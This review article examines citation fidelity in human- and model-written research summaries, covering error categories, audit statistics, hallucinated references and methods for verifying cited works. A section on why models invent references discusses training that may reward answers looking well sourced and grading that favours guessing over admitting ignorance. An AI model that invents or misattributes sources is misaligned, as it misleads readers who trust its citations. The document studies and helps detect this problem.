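# Citation fidelity in research summaries written with language models, and how errors spread

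## What makes a citation faithful

A citation links a statement to another work that supports it, or should. Baethge and Jergas (2025) write in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* that citations support the author's assertions, direct readers to earlier work and credit other scholars. Readers who do not open the cited work have to trust that the writer opened it.

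Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some research summaries. A language model produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. When asked to summarise the research on a question, it returns fluent paragraphs with references formatted as a careful human author would format them. That formatting is not evidence that the cited works exist, or that they contain what the summary attributes to them.

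Citation fidelity is the degree to which cited works exist and contain what the citing text reports. It is narrower than truth. A writer can faithfully report a study that is wrong, or make a correct statement and cite a source that doesn't support it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment reports written by AI systems, describes a report that correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a web page that has no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web.

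### One claim, one source, four questions

Each check covers one claim-source pair, meaning a checkable statement and the source that the text cites for it. A sentence that makes two statements and gives one reference contains two pairs, and so does one statement with two references. Counting pairs therefore gives different totals from counting references. In the medical studies for which Baethge and Jergas could calculate the ratio, authors drew on each reference 1.56 times on average.

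Dividing prose into pairs of claims and citations takes some judgement. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a program that removes the attribution from a sentence before checking it, so that "Smith and colleagues found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" becomes "exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". It can also be hard to tell how much a reference at the end of a passage covers, since it may support one sentence or several. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies such a reference to all the preceding uncited sentences in the passage, which will sometimes be more than the writer meant.

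A checker then puts four questions to each pair, in this order:

1. Does the work exist? If it does not, the text contains an invented reference.
2. Does the text describe the work correctly? A wrong author, year, volume or page number in a reference to a real work is a bibliographic error.
3. Does the work support the claim? If the text misreports it, that is a quotation error, whether or not there are any quotation marks.
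4. Did the finding first appear there? If the work only repeats a finding from somewhere else, the text has made a secondary citation.

Checking in this order saves labour, because nobody can compare a claim with a work that does not exist. But existence and description are less separate than the numbering implies. When a database search finds nothing, the work may be invented, it may be real but missing from the database, or the reference may be too garbled for any search to match.

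Published checks of citations use similar categories. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which tests Chinese legal research reports, checks whether a cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it applies to the claim at hand. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, sort faulty citations into those with wrong details that still lead to a real publication, those that lead to no publication, and those that credit a real source with the wrong content. Neither list covers whether the cited source is where the claim originated, although Liu and colleagues instructed their chatbots to rely on primary studies.

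Checking that a source exists and is described correctly mostly means looking it up. Checking that it supports the claim requires reading it, and a long report may contain hundreds of claim-source pairs. Researchers therefore often use a judge model, which is a language model that receives the claim and the source's text and decides whether the source supports the claim. Judge models also make mistakes, so Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand and adjusted the judge before relying on it.

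### Errors in the reference and errors in the report

The distinction between bibliographic and quotation errors is much older than language models. For *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?*, De Lacey, Record and Wade (1985) randomly picked fifty references from the first 1984 issue of each of six journals and compared them with the originals. They called a bibliographic error major if it prevented immediate identification of the source, which in practice meant a wrong journal title, volume or page number. They classed errors in an article's title or an author's name as minor. That ranking suited a library of bound volumes, but a wrong article title can be more of a problem than a wrong page number for someone who searches by title.

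Even a minor error can persist for decades. De Lacey and colleagues recount an example from a 1938 article by Clifford Dobell. In 1887, a Czech medical journal published a paper on dysentery, and an abstracter mistook the opening words of its title, "O uplavici" ("on dysentery"), for the author's name. The nonexistent O. Uplavici remained in the literature for about fifty years, and an American indexer added a doctorate to the name.

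They graded quotations on a four-level scale, from precisely correct to seriously misleading. One author had written of "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, and they graded this error as trivial. At the other end of the scale was a statement in a letter about Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. The letter cited two sources for the statement that several studies had shown patients' immediate memory span to be intact, but one was a paper on rehabilitation after brain injury that did not mention patients with the syndrome. The example also shows why the right unit to check is a statement paired with a single source, since the statement's pairing with this paper fails whatever the other source contains.

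Some citation errors are hard to spot because they keep the source's wording but change its meaning. One article reported that mortality from liver abscesses had fallen to 8% in a subset of patients who received antibiotics and adequate drainage. In the source, the 8% applied only to patients with a single abscess. Among those with several, 71% died despite the same treatment.

Later researchers have mostly reduced the four grades to two. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, counts a quotation error as major when the source fails to substantiate the claim, is unrelated to it or contradicts it. Oversimplifications, overgeneralisations and trivial inaccuracies are minor. Baethge and Jergas, whose pooled figures show some error in about one in six medical quotations, define the two grades in nearly the same way. Minor errors are easy to make, and Baethge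 and Jergas make one themselves in describing the Korsakoff case. They write that the claim rested on "sources" that never mentioned the condition, but de Lacey and colleagues had said this of only one source.

Some errors are hard to classify as major or minor. *Deep FinResearch Bench* describes an AI-written report which stated that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The timetable on the authority's own page, which the report cited, gives 3 November. A lenient grader might call the error minor because the investigation did close, but under a strict reading of Mogull's criteria it is major because the source contradicts the date. Anyone comparing two error rates needs to know how the graders classified such cases.

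Secondary citation can also lose details that limit a finding. De Lacey and colleagues found an author who wrote that in the mid-1960s an estimated 6–9% of all pre-school children poisoned themselves. The cited 1965 paper gave this figure but took it from an earlier study, which had found 6–9% among children aged one to four in one urban population over twelve months in 1957–58. After two citations, the place and the time span were missing, and the date had moved by most of a decade.

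Researchers disagree about whether secondary citations are errors. Baethge and Jergas count them as errors, partly because readers cannot find the claim in its original form and partly because the wrong people get the credit. Mogull keeps them separate, reasoning that a claim can be accurate even if the cited paper is not its original source. Of the fifteen studies Mogull compared, four counted secondary citations as quotation errors, four reported them separately and seven did not report them. Assessing a claim's origin separately from its accuracy avoids this confusion.

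### How a language model comes to attach a citation

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, divides citation methods by whether the model draws its evidence from its training or from documents it is given. For checking citations, it is useful to divide the second group again by whether the model is given the sources themselves or another model's notes on them.

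A model working from memory produces a reference as it produces any other phrase. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that references follow rigid templates, which a model can fill in even when no such work exists. The greatest risk is therefore that the cited work does not exist, followed closely by the risk that the reference describes it incorrectly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), summarising earlier measurements, reports that when the work is real, the title is the most reliable field and the DOI, the publication's permanent identifier, is the least reliable. Volume and page numbers are also often wrong. Some references show signs of both problems. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes titles that nearly paraphrase real ones and author lists assembled from surnames that sound right for the field. It may be impossible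 to tell whether such a reference is invented or a badly distorted version of a real one.

In retrieval, software turns the user's question into a search, takes the best-matching documents or passages from the web or a database, and gives their text to the model before it writes. Retrieval does not produce citations on its own, so developers have to add a way of tying sentences to sources. Some systems instead write first and then look for a source to fit each claim.

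When a model works from real documents, most of its references exist, but they support its claims less reliably. In July 2026 Liu and colleagues put medical questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search. Of the 7,676 citations they matched to a study, 3.0% had bibliographic errors, and only 23 other citations led to no real publication. Onweller and colleagues had fourteen models search the web and write cited reports. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations were on topic, but a judge model rated the facts as supported in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Those figures may be somewhat harsh, because the judge counted uncertain cases as failures, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

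The earlier questions still apply when a model can search for sources. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a bibliographic database may still corrupt the details while processing the search results. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems with web access, built on models older than those in Liu's study. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses the systems cited were dead and had no archived copy, so they had probably never existed. A false address can be attached to a real work, so these percentages don't measure how often the systems invented references.

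The remaining route runs through a deep research system, in which one or more language models search the web, read sources and write a long cited report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) presented one that would spend five to thirty minutes on a request and draw on hundreds of online sources. That is a lot of text for one model to hold, and many systems divide the work. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe the usual roles. A searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher turns the result into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which an orchestrator plans the work and sets the tasks, several readers extract snippets from documents, and an aggregator combines the snippets into "mini-reports".

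The model that writes the final sentence may never have seen the source. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, which can corrupt both the content and the citations. Summarizing a page in one line can drop a qualification, and a claim can be passed on with only some of the references it depended on. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, add that the writing model may fill gaps from memory when the gathered evidence runs short. The main risk at every handover is again that the cited source won't support the claim.

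The origin of a claim is more likely to be lost here than on the other routes, though the evidence is indirect. Yu and colleagues observe that these systems rely on sources that are prominent or found early. Such sources will often be reviews or news articles. If the searcher's note records the page where it found a figure but not where that page got it, the orchestrator can't trace the figure to its original source.

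### Five citations under inspection

The paragraph below is an invention, along with every author and study in it.

> Street trees make hot cities more bearable. Okafor and Lind (*Canopy and Pavement Temperature in Twelve Towns*, 2018) measured pavements under trees at 6 °C cooler than open pavements nearby. Marchetti (*Urban Shade and Hospital Admissions*, 2020) linked tree cover to fewer cases of heatstroke. Reyes (*Watering Young Street Trees*, 2015) found that half of unwatered saplings died in their first summer. Brandt (*Living with Street Trees*, 2019) showed that trees lower household electricity bills. A mature lime tree gives off 100 litres of water a day, according to Holm (*Urban Greening: A Review*, 2021).

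| Citation | What a checker sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor and Lind | The paper exists, the details match, and its results give a 6 °C difference from the authors' own measurements. | Sound |
| Marchetti | No database or library catalogue lists the title, and nothing by an author of that name resembles it. | Fails on existence: probably an invented reference |
| Reyes | The title leads to a real paper containing the finding, but the paper came out in 2012. | Fails on description: bibliographic error |
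| Brandt | The paper is a survey. Most residents said they believed that trees cut their bills; nobody looked at a bill. | Fails on support: major quotation error |
| Holm | The review does give 100 litres, with a reference to Dahl (1994), who measured one well-watered tree during one week in July. | Fails on origin: secondary citation |

The five citations look equally credible on the page. A program that looks up titles and dates would flag Marchetti and Reyes and pass the rest. Brandt would also pass a check of whether the source is on topic, since the survey discusses trees and electricity bills. Only a reader or a judge model with the full text would detect that the finding is about belief. A judge model would correctly pass Holm, because the review contains the number. Only a checker who follows the review's reference to Dahl would learn that the figure for "a mature lime tree" rests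 on one tree.

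## How often human authors misreport their sources

The best evidence on human citation errors comes from medicine, where researchers have compared citations with their sources since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 such studies, covering 32,074 quotations, meaning claims attributed to a source, whether or not they are word for word. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors affect 8.0% of quotations and minor errors 7.8%, while 5.3% are secondary citations. These three figures add up to more than the total because they come from different sets of studies, and only 18 of the 46 reported secondary citations.

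The studies cover texts published between 1984 and 2022. Baethge and Jergas detected no improvement over that time, despite continued published complaints about such errors. But their estimate of the trend is imprecise. Its confidence interval ranges from a fall of more than half in the odds of an error since 1984 to a rough doubling.

An average error rate doesn't show how much the errors matter. Baethge and Jergas mention an earlier study by Baethge in which 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to the citing paper's message and only 5% were negligible. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) describes a short 1980 letter about opioid use among hospital inpatients, which later authors cited uncritically as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe. The letter received more than 600 citations.

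### How researchers audit citations

Researchers who check citations usually choose a few journals, draw a random sample of references and compare each cited work with the passage that cites it. Ideally two people do this independently and then settle their disagreements, but only 15 of the 28 studies reviewed in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) used two or more independent raters.

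In *Citation Inaccuracies in Orthopaedic Surgery*, Nakken, Aquilino and colleagues (2026) checked all 229 references in the seven scientific articles of a 2024 issue of *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*. They obtained the full text of every cited work, and where an article had cited a secondary source, they also checked the original. They found errors in 20.1% of references, including major errors in 9.2%. Counting accurate secondary citations as improper raises the total to 27.5%. Error rates differed widely between articles; one had a single error in 24 references and another had ten in 36.

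Raters can agree by chance, especially when most citations are sound. Two people who each labelled a random 17% of citations as wrong would agree 72% of the time. Some researchers therefore report kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Only seven of the 46 studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled reported kappa, and it averaged 0.73 in those seven, which is good by the usual convention.

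Agreement seems to be much worse on minor errors. Jergas and Baethge found one study that gave a separate kappa for them, and it was 0.26. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, by Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, uses a collection of human-checked citations with a kappa of only 0.31 for whether a citation was accurate. Nakken and colleagues also disagreed among themselves about how to grade errors, and chose the more severe grade whenever two seemed to fit. Another team could reasonably have chosen the milder grade and reported fewer major errors from the same articles.

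### Counting references or counting quotations

In 2015 Jergas and Baethge put the total error rate at 25.4%, and that figure is still repeated. Sarol and colleagues, for example, begin by stating that an estimated 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate. But most of the studies behind the estimate divided the number of errors by the number of references rather than by the number of citations, and authors often cite a reference more than once.

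Suppose an article has 50 references and uses them 78 times, which is the average ratio in the medical studies. Thirteen of those uses are wrong, and they involve eleven different references. An auditor could report any of three rates:

- 17% of quotations are wrong (13 of 78).
- 22% of references have at least one error (11 of 50).
- There are 26 errors per 100 references (13 for 50), which many studies have reported as "26%".

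For their 2025 review, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations when a study had counted only references. Applying the same correction to the 28 studies in their 2015 review reduced the error rate from 25.4% to 17.0%, so most of the apparent improvement between the two reviews comes from the change in calculation.

Mogull had made a similar correction in 2017, converting 24.1 errors per 100 references across 15 studies to an error rate of 14.5% per quotation. That figure leaves out secondary citations, which made up 10.4% of quotations in the seven studies that reported them. Mogull also classed 65% of errors as major, whereas Baethge and Jergas found major and minor errors about equally common. The difference is probably partly because many studies count secondary citations as minor errors, and Mogull removed them where the data allowed.

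The correction may lower the error rate too much. If an article uses a reference twice and the auditors check only the first use, adding the second to the denominator treats it as correct, although nobody checked it. Mogull's review includes a study that checked only the first use, and several others that did not explain which use they had checked.

Baethge and Jergas's data would also fit an error rate nearer 20% than 17%. The rate was 12.7% in the 22 studies where they had estimated the number of quotations and 21.5% in the other 24. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 to undo the correction gives about 20%, so the correction could account for most of the gap. Baethge and Jergas consider their total more likely to be too low than too high.

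### Why the results differ so much

The overall average is a poor guide to any particular set of papers. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find an error rate from 5% to 46%. Some of this spread comes from differences in counting and in what the raters considered an error.

The measured error rate also depends on which journals are sampled. Mogull's recalculated rates run from 4.1% in a sample of psychiatry journals to 34.2% in a sample of orthopaedic journals, but a second orthopaedic study, done about two years later by similar methods, gave 17.9%. Two journals appeared in both orthopaedic samples, and their rates barely changed, with about 23% and 20% for one and 16% both times for the other. The gap between the studies therefore probably comes from the remaining journals. Baethge and Jergas found only a weak tendency for journals with higher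 impact factors to have fewer errors.

### Rates in other fields

Errors are about as common outside medicine. In *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, Smith and Cumberledge (2020) checked 250 citations and found that 25% did not support the claim. They drew the citations evenly from five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, according to Times Higher Education. Both researchers later worked on an audit of five history journals. The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate* reports that audit's error rate as 24.27%. The two rates may be close partly because the same people applied the same standard.

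Jergas and Baethge describe a study of 306 references in ecology, of which 7.2% did not support the statement they were cited for, 11.1% were ambiguous and 5.6% were secondary citations. In psychology, the Association for Psychological Science's *Cite the Good Cite* cites *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, by Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024), for the estimate that one citation in ten completely mischaracterises the cited study's findings. *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025) discusses a study of briefs that the American Psychological Association had submitted to courts. In those briefs, 7% of citations completely misrepresented the research and another 20% left out key qualifiers. Either kind of error could mislead a judge, such as one who reads "witnesses misidentify suspects" without the conditions of the experiment.

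Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, emailed 127,928 researchers and showed each one a paragraph that cited their work, taken from an open-access article published between 2018 and 2020. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. The rate ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering and technology. The difference was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the fields are alike, because only 98 respondents were in engineering and technology and four in five worked in the health or life sciences. Only about 2% of those invited took part, partly because spam filters blocked the emails, and those who did may not be typical.

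The survey's error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Respondents said that their article contradicted the citing statement or was unrelated to it in 8.1% of cases, almost the same as the rate of major errors in medicine. Another 29.5% said that it supported the statement only partially. The error rate is 8% if an error means no support, 17% if it means an inappropriate citation, and 38% if it means anything less than full support. Of the respondents who thought a citation oversimplified their work, 44% still considered it appropriate.

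Cited authors seldom try to correct the record. Nearly half of the respondents had seen inappropriate citations of their work and done nothing, and only 11.3% had ever taken action. Some who had written to editors or authors reported that nothing happened.

Science's *‘Lazy’ authors?* (2025), a news report apparently about this survey, also changed the denominator. It reported that one in six *papers* mischaracterise work they cite, whereas Wakeling and colleagues had found that one in six *citations* did so. If errors occurred at random in one in six citations, fewer than one in a hundred papers with 34 references would be free of them.

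### Comparing people with models

A fair comparison of people and language models would give both the same questions and count errors in the same way. It should count each pairing of a claim with its source, and apply the same rule to untraceable references for both. Jergas and Baethge excluded such references from their count. In human writing, that mostly removes a few garbled entries, but for a model it would remove the references it invented.

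Human and model citations also need to be compared on the same severity scale. Onweller and colleagues measured support rates of 39% to 77% for leading models. Comparing these with a human error rate of 17% would exaggerate the difference, since only 62% of the respondents to Wakeling's survey said that their article fully supported the statement citing it. That figure falls within the models' range, but the texts and raters differ too much to show that people and models are equally accurate.

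A researcher with a university library can read papers that a model searching the open web cannot, so comparing their citation accuracy would partly measure their access to full text. Lack of access also affects checking. Nakken and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade references they had already graded by hand, but they could not upload the cited papers, and ChatGPT rated the citations from general knowledge. The researchers had to abandon the comparison, which would have tested ChatGPT's ability to check citations rather than write them.

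Raters should not know whether a person or a model wrote each claim, because someone who expects a model to make things up may read its citations more suspiciously. The writing style can reveal the author, so one solution is to show raters only the source and a plain rewording of the claim that keeps its meaning.

Comparing human and model writers requires common standards, even when a judge model checks the citations. Sarol and colleagues tested a judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which caught only 51% of known errors. When they ran it on 2,898 citations in published biomedical articles, it marked 34% as wrong. If the true error rate were 17%, about three-quarters of those would be false alarms. Using this judge for the models and human raters for the people would make the models look worse even if both cited sources equally accurately.

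The human texts must also be of the right kind and date. Most of the medical audits examined original research articles and few examined reviews, which are closer to what people ask models to write. The error rate in human-written reviews could well be higher. In Wakeling's survey, authors were less likely to approve of citations that used their work for general background (69%) than for methods or data (76%), and a research summary consists largely of background citations. Authors may also have used a language model for anything written since late 2022. Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI.

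None of these audits had the same blinded raters assess both human and machine writing, and Liu and colleagues and Onweller and colleagues tested only models. A study comparing the two would need about 775 claim-source pairs for each to distinguish an error rate of 17% from one of 12% by the usual statistical standards. Of the 23 recent audits that Wakeling and colleagues reviewed, 19 had checked fewer than 400 citations.

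## Checking that a cited work exists

Auditors of human writing seldom have to ask whether a cited work exists. A checker of model-written text has to start with that question.

### Why models invent references

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique. It gave "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", supposedly published in 2010 by Chitturi and three co-authors. No such paper exists, but the journal and some of the named authors do, and a real paper has a title that begins "RFM and CLV". GPT-4.1 had followed the usual format of a reference and filled it in partly with pieces of real ones.

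Whether a model gets a reference's details right depends largely on how often the reference occurred in the training text. Outsiders can't count that for GPT-4.1, so Niimi used each paper's citation count as a stand-in. Niimi prompted GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. For the real papers, the reference's similarity to the true record correlated with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). The curve bends at about 90 citations and levels off near 1,200, beyond which GPT-4.1 reproduced records almost word for word. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journal names and volume numbers.

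An invented reference has no citation count, so this correlation only describes how well one model recalled papers that exist. But data on invented references fit the same pattern. In the *GhostCite* experiment, thirteen models listed computer science papers. They invented 28% of the references dated 2000 and 99% of those dated 2025. New papers have had little time to gather citations, and the newest came out after the models' training ended. The titles that recurred most across repeated runs were famous ones.

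*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical reason why a model may produce false facts even if its training text contains none. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. It starts from the Good-Turing estimate, an old statistical result that the share of facts in new text that never appeared in the training text roughly equals the share of training facts that appeared exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in new text will not have appeared in the training text.

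The second step assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A calibrated model must give about a fifth of its probability to birthdays missing from its training data. Nothing in that data shows which of these birthdays are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that fifth goes to false birthdays.

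Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, N is a billion and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least about 19%.

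This argument applies less well to references than to birthdays. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited paper usually appears several times, on its authors' web pages and in publication indexes, so few references occur only once. They conclude that there is no statistical reason a model must invent titles, and suggest that it may lack the capacity to store them all. Niimi's results fit that suggestion, since GPT-4.1 still garbled references to papers that other authors had cited dozens of times.

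Kalai and colleagues argue that models with poor recall answer anyway because of the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. They propose penalizing wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

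Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs that training encourages models to invent citations. The main comparison used 900 questions on case law, science and medicine, and twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. The rate of invention was 4.8% in base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 56.7% after the further training that turns them into assistants. Asking for citations in the prompt raised the rate sharply in the assistants but not, on the whole, in the base models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

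One would expect this if training rewards answers that look well sourced, but also if it merely teaches models to do as the prompt asks. Naboulsi had registered a more specific prediction, that training would increase invention most on the questions where an invented reference would help most, but that prediction failed. Naboulsi considers the cause unproven, because settling it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

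### How often models invent them

The first measurements come from models that developers have long since replaced. Naboulsi reports that Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports a 2024 finding by Chelli and colleagues that only 16–20% of the DOIs in model-written medical references were correct.

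*GhostCite* tested thirteen models released between December 2024 and September 2025. Each prompt asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in one of 40 areas of computer science, in a strict machine-readable format. Half of the 331,809 usable references were invented. DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 had the lowest rate, at 14%, while the rate was 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's small Hunyuan model. These rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they invent references in ordinary use, because a model that could recall only six papers on a topic had to make up the rest or return too few.

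Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers. In April and July 2026, they asked the models, with web search off, to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and identifier. Across all 26 models, 55% of responses gave a title that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The figure was 35% for the five models released in 2026.

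Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but 52.1% of the time it declined to answer on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and invented 13.0%. Which model did better depends on whether refusals are included in the denominator and on how much a refusal inconveniences the user, who at least knows that the reference still needs to be looked up.

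Many references that led to a real paper still contained errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both named a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time, but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 79% of those cases and Sonnet 4.5 in only 29%. The typical error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

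Topaz and colleagues could also test whether models repeat invented references that are already in print, because 50 of their 69 passages had originally contained one. The models' references for those gaps bore little resemblance to the original ones, which suggests that the models were making up new references. The choice of passages may have raised the rates, though, because there may be no real paper that fits a gap left by an invented one.

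Web search appears to make a large difference. In Topaz and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 without web search named a real paper with a working identifier 75.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT running GPT-5.5 and two other chatbots, all with web search, and only about 0.3% of citations led to no real publication. Part of that gap comes from the task, because Topaz and colleagues asked for one particular missing reference, while a chatbot answering a medical question can cite whatever it finds.

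In *GhostCite*, by contrast, turning on search together with step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. One possible reason is that the models did not always search. While testing reference checkers in *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) noticed that commercial models did not reliably search even when the prompt told them to.

Studies disagree on whether asking for more references leads to more invented ones. *GhostCite* shows no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references, but *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which used cardiology questions, did find a difference. No tool invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh entry and nine of them on a broad, emerging topic. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one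 would expect if the model ran out of suitable papers before filling the list.

A low rate of invented references can also be misleading. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40 references, but 34 were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up. The reviewers verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* reports that the chatbot cited the same review under more than half of fifteen topics. That review was one of only four articles whose details it got entirely right, so counting every reference made it look more accurate than counting each work once would have.

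In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held conversations with models about law, research, medicine and programming, and found that web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate from about 60% to about 30%. Outside programming, they counted a claim as a failure if the reference was wrong or if the source didn't contain the claim, so these rates don't measure how often the model invented a reference.

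A model may get the details of a reference wrong even when it has the paper's title and first author and can search for the rest. The *BibTeX* study gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference. All three could search, and did so for 97% of the requests. They got 83.6% of reference fields right, but only 50.9% of references were right in every field. The share of correct fields fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. These three figures would have been much closer if search had made up for gaps in the models' memory. Gemini came closest to this, with 83.4% of fields right on the recent papers, compared with about 55% for the other two.

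The surest way to prevent invented citations is to let the model choose only from works that software has already found. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models picked about ten references from a list of records in the prompt. For each model, at most 1.2% of citations matched no record on the list, and the software deleted those.

### Checking a reference step by step

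Most automatic checkers follow roughly the same procedure, which a person can also carry out by hand.

1. Split the reference into title, authors, year, journal or conference, and any identifiers. Garbled text from a PDF can make a real work impossible to find. CiteVerifier, the program behind *GhostCite*, therefore has a language model split the reference again if every search fails, and then repeats the searches.
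2. Look up the identifier and read the record it leads to. A working identifier proves only that some work has that identifier. In one response that Topaz and colleagues examined, the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease came with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. If there are two identifiers, they should lead to the same work. Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, warns that models often combine one paper's DOI with another's preprint number.
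3. Search for the title in several databases, because none is complete. Topaz and colleagues used PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. CiteVerifier tries the computer science index DBLP, then Google Scholar and then the open web, and stops at the first match.
4. Compare the title, authors and year with those of the best match.
5. Give whatever remains unmatched to a person.

Comparing titles requires a rule for how much difference to tolerate. CiteVerifier and Topaz and colleagues both score similarity from 0 to 1 and use 0.9 as the cutoff, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. *GhostCite* reports a test of this cutoff in which only 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with half of model-generated references. A title that differs from a real one by a single word can still pass, so Topaz and colleagues also checked each match by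 hand.

A check of the author list should cover more than the first author, since models usually get that name right. Topaz and colleagues required every listed surname and first initial to match in order, but accepted lists shortened with "et al." In the *BibTeX* study, 91% of references had the right first author, but only 80% had all the right surnames. Truncated lists and formatting differences, such as accents and prefixes, explain about 60% of that drop, so a strict comparison will also reject some harmless variations. The check should allow small differences in year because many papers first appear as preprints. Nearly half of the quantum computing papers in the study existed in two versions.

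A reference to a web page needs a different test. Rao and colleagues searched for archived copies to tell invented addresses from pages that had since disappeared. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy does not prove that an address was invented. An error such as "access forbidden" usually means that the site blocks automated requests, and 99.7% of the pages that returned such an error turned out to be live.

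Rao and colleagues also let models run this test on their own links while answering. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, with similar results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also ran the test but kept proposing addresses that had already failed.

The last step, checking flagged references by hand, takes the most labour. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month on the 2,530 references that CiteVerifier had flagged in conference papers. They found that 51.4% were real publications, 19.4% were websites or other non-academic sources, and 29.2% were wrong or untraceable. One incorrect reference had the right authors and conference but gave the title as "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", when the paper's actual title is about three times as long. A checker who stopped at the failed search would have concluded that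 the paper was made up, rather than that the reference had a bibliographic error.

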